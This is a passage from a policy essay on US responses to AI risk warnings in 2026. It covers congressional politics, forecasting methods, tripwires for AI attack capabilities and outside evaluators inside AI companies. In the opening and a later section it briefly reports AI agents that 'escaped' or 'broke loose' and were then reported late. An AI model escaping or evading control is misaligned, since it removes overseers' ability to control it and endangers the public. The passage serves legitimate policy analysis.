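Voluntary restraint has a mixed record. It worked when Anthropic decided how to release Mythos, but it worked badly when companies had to admit that their agents had escaped, which is embarrassing and may scare off customers. A duty to report incidents would cost little and would not slow research much, so the administration's arguments for regulatory restraint barely apply to it. Under the cost–loss rule, even a small chance of serious harm justifies a measure this cheap.

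### Congress and the voters

Congress could make mandatory what the White House only requests. Before September it had held hearings on AI but done little else. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who sits on several relevant subcommittees, said that AI was developing so fast that it was hard for lawmakers to keep up. Because AI affects jobs, defence, crime and much else, no single committee is responsible for it. In late September the only step Congress could plausibly take before the elections was a "relatively toothless measure" on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026).

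Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and by 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question asked about AI and data centres together, so the result does not show how many voters were worried about dangerous models. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many were thinking about electricity bills and building sites.

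The winners had still not settled who would be in charge of AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) relays a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. These leaders may believe every warning about AI and still not want a rival to handle it. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee.

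By early December lawmakers had proposed federal safety standards, independent testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" to stop an out-of-control system. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence permanently. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports no clear agreement on which proposals could become law, or on whether a federal law should override state laws. Lawmakers who agree about the danger can disagree for years about overriding state laws, because a weak federal law that replaced California's and New York's might leave the country with fewer safeguards than it has now.

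Some members of Congress had begun to act. More than two dozen House members, from both parties, had joined a new AI safety caucus that plans to assess incidents as they happen and advise Congress on its response. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting a bill on advanced models so that it would override only weaker state laws, though her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Any such bill would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

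### Which explanation fits which event

At least eight explanations for the American response are in circulation, and none of them covers the whole year:

| Explanation | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | The response to Mythos in April | The cancelled signing; the weak response to Hugging Face |
| Vividness | The speed of that response | Why an actual attack had less effect than a new product |
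| Sacks's departure in March | How a draft order got as far as a signing ceremony | The cancellation, which he helped to bring about |
| Company lobbying | The cancellation, the shorter review and the wording of the accord | Why Trump signed an order at all |
| Fear of contradicting Trump | Officials' silence in September | The order that his staff drafted in the spring |
| Competition with China | The preference for voluntary measures | The approval of chip sales to China |
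| Split committees | The lack of a law from Congress | Anything the White House did |
| The midterm elections | The accord, five weeks before the vote | The response in April; the "hoax" remarks |

It is hard to tell whether officials acted in April because the evidence was new or because it was vivid, since Mythos provided both. The Hugging Face case also provided both, yet officials did little, so seeing a danger for themselves is not always enough to make officials act. The clearest difference between the two cases is that in April officials could do something that the companies would accept and that did not contradict the president. Two cases are far too few to show that this difference generally determines whether officials act.

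Sacks left his post within weeks of the Mythos announcement, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed to the change in the spring. The Week's *AI* quotes the journalist Tina Nguyen, who gives both as causes, along with the rules that other countries were beginning to write. Sacks's departure removed an opponent from the meetings at which staff prepared the order, but he could still call the president, which turned out to matter more than his absence from the meetings.

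The evidence for lobbying is more direct. Michael Garcia, a policy official at CISA until June, told Sanger and Volz that technology executives call the president when they hear of a policy they dislike, and that the policy then changes or is dropped. The events of 21 May closely fit this pattern, which Garcia had seen from inside. But lobbying explains the content of the measures better than it explains why they exist. If the companies could block whatever they disliked, the opponents of the May order would not have had to accept an order in June. A later draft order, which would have created a self-regulatory body for developers of the most advanced models, did stall, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

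Garcia also spoke of "a fear of getting ahead of the president". White House staff had shown little sign of this fear in the spring, when they wrote an order, sent out invitations and were taken aback when Trump refused to sign. His refusal gave them good reason to be cautious afterwards. At a cybersecurity conference in September, Cairncross spoke of balancing innovation with security but did not directly address the agents that had broken loose, though he had led the response to Mythos. Such silence makes it hard for outsiders to know what officials believe, and an anonymous survey would reveal more than their speeches do.

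The administration gives competition with China as its reason, which fits most of the record but fits the chip trade badly. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May, ten days before Trump cancelled the signing to protect the American lead, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had been shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped the shipments. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Still, if the administration cared about the lead above all else, it would have been more careful with the chips than with a voluntary 30-day review.

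The elections may explain the timing of the accord, since 64% of Americans told pollsters in September that AI was developing too fast. But the president called their fears a hoax seven weeks before the vote, so he was probably not thinking mainly of those voters. The meeting of 3 December may reflect the new Democratic majorities, or may just be the next step in an agreement that the companies had already signed. A better test will come in 2027, when Democratic committees can demand documents and testimony from the administration. Those documents may show what officials believed about AI in the spring and summer of 2026, and whether anyone had given them the forecasts.

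## Methods for making warnings count

American officials improvised their responses to the AI events of 2026. Governments have also tried to decide in advance how to handle warnings, using methods ranging from rules about wording to an office whose whole job is to disagree. Each method helps with only some of the steps from forecast to action, and researchers have properly tested very few of them.

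### Numbers instead of words

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to write it, meant about a 65% chance. When he learned that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance, Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

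In 1964 Kent proposed giving each phrase a fixed meaning, so that "probable", for example, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", objected that numbers would make guesswork look like science. The US intelligence agencies have since adopted a similar scale in their analytic standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
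| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

A shared scale of probability terms prevents officials from misreading a phrase, but its bands are too wide for some decisions. For example, a deputy minister might have to decide whether to buy valves for every water utility, which is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 34%. Analysts would call both 25% and 40% "unlikely", so she needs the number.

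To test how much accuracy is lost by using the bands, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to match phrases like these. The forecasts became consistently less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. In separate experiments, national security professionals who read numerical probabilities were less willing to approve risky actions, and more willing to gather information first, than those who read verbal ones. This is evidence against the poets' fear that numbers make officials reckless. But when professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were less accurate. The decisions in these experiments were hypothetical.

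An official making a real decision can receive probability estimates and set them aside. In 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him estimates ranging from about 40% to 95% for the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular house in Pakistan. Obama later said he had treated the question as a coin flip. The advisers were judging largely the same evidence, so he had reason to ask why they disagreed, but their disagreement did not make the probability 50%.

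### Forecasting tournaments

A minister who hears from two confident experts needs to know which of them is usually right, and forecasting tournaments can provide that track record. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid academic teams to recruit volunteers and have them forecast hundreds of world events. IARPA scored every forecast once the outcome was known. Both the forecasts that Friedman rounded and those in which Augenblick and Rabin found too much movement came from this tournament.

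The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat the other teams so clearly that IARPA dropped the others after two years. About an hour of training improved its volunteers' accuracy by roughly 10%. Most of the top 2%, whom the project called superforecasters, kept doing well in later years, so their results were not just luck.

When volunteer forecasters and intelligence analysts both used a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes, they did about equally well. That is impressive, because the analysts had access to secrets and the volunteers relied on public information. The popular claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than the analysts rests on an unfair comparison, because the project used a better formula to combine its volunteers' forecasts than the analysts had for theirs.

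Officials made little use of the results. The American agencies ran an internal prediction market from 2010 to 2020. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, who studied its history, attribute its closure more to bureaucratic obstacles than to inaccuracy. An official who receives only a probability also has little to tell colleagues who ask for reasons. In 2020, Britain started Cosmic Bazaar, a similar platform for its civil servants.

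For AI, the main limitation of forecasting tournaments is that they cover short periods. The IARPA questions usually closed within a year. A minister can use tournament results to identify who is good at predicting next year's cyberattack tests, but she can't learn who is right about AGI from those results or from the forecasts of 2025 test scores.

### An office that disagrees

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence created a small unit to argue against its own assessments. The unit's officers write papers that make the opposite case, and can send them directly to the head of military intelligence and to senior decision-makers. Israel also built up research staff in Mossad and the foreign ministry, so that ministers would have a second opinion.

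An office assigned to object to everything lets analysts disagree without risking their careers, and makes it harder for an assumption to go unchallenged for months. But because the office always objects, the fact that it has objected gives officials no information (a likelihood ratio of 1). Officials should change their minds only if its paper contains evidence or an argument they had missed. The office could help by adding to each paper its honest estimate of the probability that the objection is right. If it usually writes 5% and one day writes 40%, officials have a reason to keep reading.

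Experiments also suggest that people respond less to an assigned dissenter than to a sincere one. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups had more original ideas when a member really disagreed than when one was told to play devil's advocate.

The unit did not prevent the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. A former intelligence officer, writing in The Cipher Brief, counts that attack among the cases in which signals accumulated and the response did not change. Either the unit shared the general view of Hamas and so failed at its job, or it objected and its papers had become so routine that busy commanders could ignore them. Choosing better officers might help in the first case, but the remedy in the second would have been to oblige someone to answer the objections.

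The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) recommends that the American agencies reconsider a reserve of former intelligence officers whom they could recall in an emergency, which would offer another source of dissent. The committee argues that these officers could restore lost expertise and, as newcomers, limit groupthink and loyalty to old analytic positions. However, former officers may have helped write those positions, so they might defend them.

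### Reviewing assumptions

The national plan for water security in the first example assumed that shutting off a town's water takes a team of specialists. Assumption-based planning, a method that RAND developed for the US Army in the late 1980s, is meant to find beliefs like this before events disprove them. Planners first list the assumptions in a plan. They then pick out those that are both load-bearing, so that the plan fails without them, and vulnerable, so that they could plausibly fail within the plan's lifetime. For each of these, the planners choose three things:

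- **Signposts** are observable signs that the assumption is weakening. For the water plan, one would be a single amateur taking over a test system with help from an AI model.
- **Shaping actions** make the assumption more likely to hold. The ministry could pay utilities to repair flaws in their control software.
- **Hedging actions** limit the damage if it fails. The valves at the four largest utilities are a hedge.

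The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) proposes signposts for the whole of national security based on practical abilities, such as automating research or working alone for long periods, instead of academic test scores. The proposal grew out of a meeting at the US Capitol in September 2025, where many participants thought that officials should rely less on predicted dates and more on preparations that would be useful whatever happened. Chorev and Predd's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) similarly argues that leaders, whether optimistic or pessimistic about the technology, need to be ready to adapt their plans.

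No good experiment shows that reviewing assumptions makes officials' plans better. Intelligence agencies teach it as one of many "structured analytic techniques", few of which researchers have tested. The best-known technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts score every piece of evidence against every explanation. David Mandel and colleagues gave intelligence analysts a problem whose correct answer could be calculated. Those who had learned and used the technique were slightly less accurate than those who had not. By contrast, the researchers reduced the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging the analysts' answers.

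Assumption reviews may still be useful despite this, because they are meant to reveal what a plan depends on, which does not require an accurate probability. They also take little effort, and even a brief review might have exposed a belief such as the Soviet uranium estimate. But the people who made an assumption often carry out the review themselves, and may approve the assumption without examining it.

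To collect better evidence, the House Intelligence Committee recommends that agencies examine when and why they were right, in addition to holding their usual post-mortems after failures. Reviewers would ask whether evidence existed that could have disproved the analysts' theory, and whether analysts would have read the same reports differently if the reports had been about another country. Over time, these reviews would correct the bias in lists of famous failures.

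### A tripwire for the water supply

A tripwire is an observable result, fixed in advance, that triggers an agreed action. Someone who thinks AI will never be able to attack a water utility can still agree on what to do if a test shows that it can, so the government can make a plan without first settling the argument about forecasts.

Many ministries would set the threshold too late, at the point where a model can carry out the whole attack. Suppose the attack takes a skilled person 40 hours, the valves take 18 months to fit, and open models trail closed ones by as little as four months. The deputy minister then has to order the valves 14 months before a closed model can do the whole job. Her threshold should be:

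length of the whole attack ÷ 2^((lead time − lag) ÷ doubling time)

If the length of task that models can manage doubles every four months, this is 40 ÷ 2^3.5, or about 3.5 hours. If it doubles every seven months, it is 40 ÷ 2², or 10 hours. She chooses 3.5 hours, because with a threshold of 10 hours and fast progress the valves would be six months late. The ministry and the institute agree on the following:

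| Part | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Test | The institute gives each leading closed model 40 attempts at a 3.5-hour stage of an attack on a replica of a utility's control system |
| Threshold | At least 20 successes |
| Owner | The deputy minister, or whoever holds her post |
| Action | She orders valves for every utility within two weeks, using 340 million that the legislature has already set aside |

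Making more attempts reduces the risk of a false alarm. If the institute made only 10 attempts and required five successes, a model with a true success rate of 30% would pass by luck about 15% of the time. If it tested four such models, there would be a nearly even chance that at least one would set off the tripwire by mistake. With 40 attempts and 20 required successes, each model's chance of passing by luck would be below 1%.

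The agreement can still fail. A company may refuse to let the institute test its model, so the ministry should also decide what happens if one does. The replica may be easier to attack than a real utility, and whoever set the threshold can change it.

AI companies have adopted their own tripwires, which *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes as conditional red lines. When a model reaches a certain ability, the company must have stronger security or safety measures in place. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

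There is a serious argument for the change. If a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses its influence. But this was just as true when Anthropic made the promise, so it doesn't fully explain why the company changed its mind. By 2026, competition was fiercer and a pause would have hurt Anthropic far more. Anthropic had also set the threshold itself, would have judged whether it had been reached, and would have borne the losses from pausing. Few organisations in that position would keep a promise that had become so damaging to their business.

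Governments can also weaken a tripwire, as the American ambassador in Kabul may have done by disregarding the Pentagon's triggers for an evacuation. But a rule that nobody could change would be foolish, since the ministry might learn that the valves do not work. A reasonable compromise is to let the legislature change the threshold if it publishes its reasons and gives several months' notice, during which the old threshold stays in force. This would prevent the deputy minister from raising the threshold in the week a model passed the test.

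### Standing bodies, real and proposed

Somebody has to run such tests, read the results and make sure officials act on them. The Cipher Brief essay argues that in most governments nobody is responsible for this work. Because an intelligence officer's job ends with the warning and a policymaker's begins with the decision, a correct warning can go unheeded. The author wants a named official to be responsible for turning warnings into action, and leaders to rehearse doing so.

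His main example is Ukraine. American intelligence agencies publicly and correctly predicted the invasion of February 2022, but the heaviest sanctions and most of the additional weapons came only after Russia attacked. The company whose intelligence team he led moved its people out in time. The comparison is a little unfair to governments, because moving staff harms nobody if the warning proves wrong, whereas sanctions can deter an invasion only while they are still a threat. His argument about incentives is stronger. An official who acts on a mistaken warning takes the blame personally, but the blame for ignoring a correct one is spread across many people.

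By early December 2026 Americans had created or proposed several bodies to deal with warnings about AI:

| Body | Status | Who would act on its findings |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee | Required by law; no public sign by 30 June that it existed | The Pentagon's leaders |
| Pentagon "AGI Preparedness Initiative" | Proposed in June 2026 | The Pentagon's chief AI officer |
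| Government-wide centre for AI risk | Proposed in January 2026 | Several agencies |
| Weekly AI risks council | Proposed in August 2026 | One White House official |
| Independent evaluators at Anthropic | At work since October 2026 | Anthropic |
| Independent evaluators at OpenAI | Agreements signed in November 2026 | OpenAI |

The steering committee has the clearest duty to consider forecasts. Congress ordered its creation in the defence act of December 2025, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text. The committee must analyse where advanced AI is heading "across multiple time horizons", including towards AGI, and write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist. It must also study what adversaries may do with AI. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff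 chair it, so its members have the power to change plans. The law set a deadline of 1 April 2026 for creating the committee and requires a report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified part for the public.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public material by 30 June showing whether the Pentagon had met the April deadline. They point out that the law does not require the Pentagon to announce this, so the silence is weak evidence that nothing had happened. They worry more about what the committee will be able to do. It has no staff or budget of its own and is required to meet only once every three months, so it may hold just three or four meetings before its report is due. Its busy members may send subordinates, who can draft a report but cannot settle a disagreement between the army and the navy. The committee expires on 31 December 2027, 11 months after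 the report is due, and the law gives it no task for those months.

Pressure from Congress could help. In March Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary about the committee's importance for competition with China and asked for a briefing within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would add a permanent initiative to prepare the Pentagon for AGI. But such bodies also need staff. By February 2026 the Pentagon office that has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its 10 posts (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026).

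One of the 20 recommendations in the House Intelligence Committee's report, published on 31 August, concerns "Black Swan" risks from AI. The committee warns that advanced models could make it much easier for terrorists to carry out destructive attacks, for example with a biological weapon. It advises policymakers to "carefully consider" how to prevent this, and it advises intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* (2026) criticizes the report for naming no specific measure against an AI disaster. The criticism is fair, because in terms of the four steps, the committee has accepted the warning but proposed no plan.

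The Federation of American Scientists proposes a government-wide centre for AI risk, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. The US government set up that centre in 2004 because the CIA, the FBI and other agencies had each held pieces of information about the 11 September attacks. Its record suggests what a similar body for AI could achieve. In December 2009 a passenger tried to blow up an aircraft near Detroit. The House Intelligence Committee recounts that analysts at the CIA and the counterterrorism centre could have seen the relevant information, but failed to search every database and connect what they had. The centre had helped make the information available to the right analysts, but this had not changed what anyone believed. The committee still considers the centre effective, and notes that the public rarely hears about the attacks it helps to stop. This may well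 be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

*Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), by a former director of the US cyber agency CISA, makes the most demanding proposal. Technical leaders from the AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials every week to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities. They would write a secret assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, and send it to one White House official, who could order more tests, convene an emergency response or go to the president. The author says this would need no new agency or law, and cites a similar partnership on cyber defence at CISA.

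The weekly schedule suits a technology that changes this quickly. It would also have shortened the reporting delays after the Hugging Face attack, if companies had told the council what they knew. But the council would mainly ask for the "most dangerous plausible story" that fits the signals. Friedman found that people asked about only one side of a question tend to overestimate its likelihood, so the council should also ask for the most likely harmless explanation and put a probability on both. Otherwise it could send the White House a frightening story every week, and officials would soon stop reading them.

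The Super Intelligence Force has the senior members such a council would need. But its publicly reported meetings in October and November were four weeks apart, and it has concentrated on policy for the whole field rather than on regularly judging new incidents.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Government testers usually miss the months when a company uses a new model internally. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In principle, these evaluators would give the public an informed source that does not sell the model.

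Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work.

 NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

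| Level | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

Evaluators at the second and third levels can publicly challenge a redaction. These terms followed hard bargaining, because Anthropic and OpenAI both feared leaks of trade secrets and had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish.

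A company's control over publication mainly affects how much an official can learn from the absence of a warning. Suppose an evaluator would publish a warning with probability 0.8 if a danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. If no warning appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and an official who began at 10% should fall to just under 3%. If the company can block half of all warnings, the probability of no warning rises to 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.9 if it is not. The ratio is then 0.67, and the official should fall only to about 7%. A published warning is equally strong evidence whether or not the company can block warnings.

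OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they lack the employee-level access Altman pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, whose terms are weaker, and did not mention his pledge. Mowshowitz hopes that this first phase will lead to fuller access. If it does not, OpenAI will have weakened a public commitment in about two months.

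Both companies also choose their own evaluators and can decline to renew the arrangement. The administration has shown little interest in making it compulsory. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the accord was signed, Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. If METR finds something alarming at Anthropic, it can tell the public, but no American official is required to respond.
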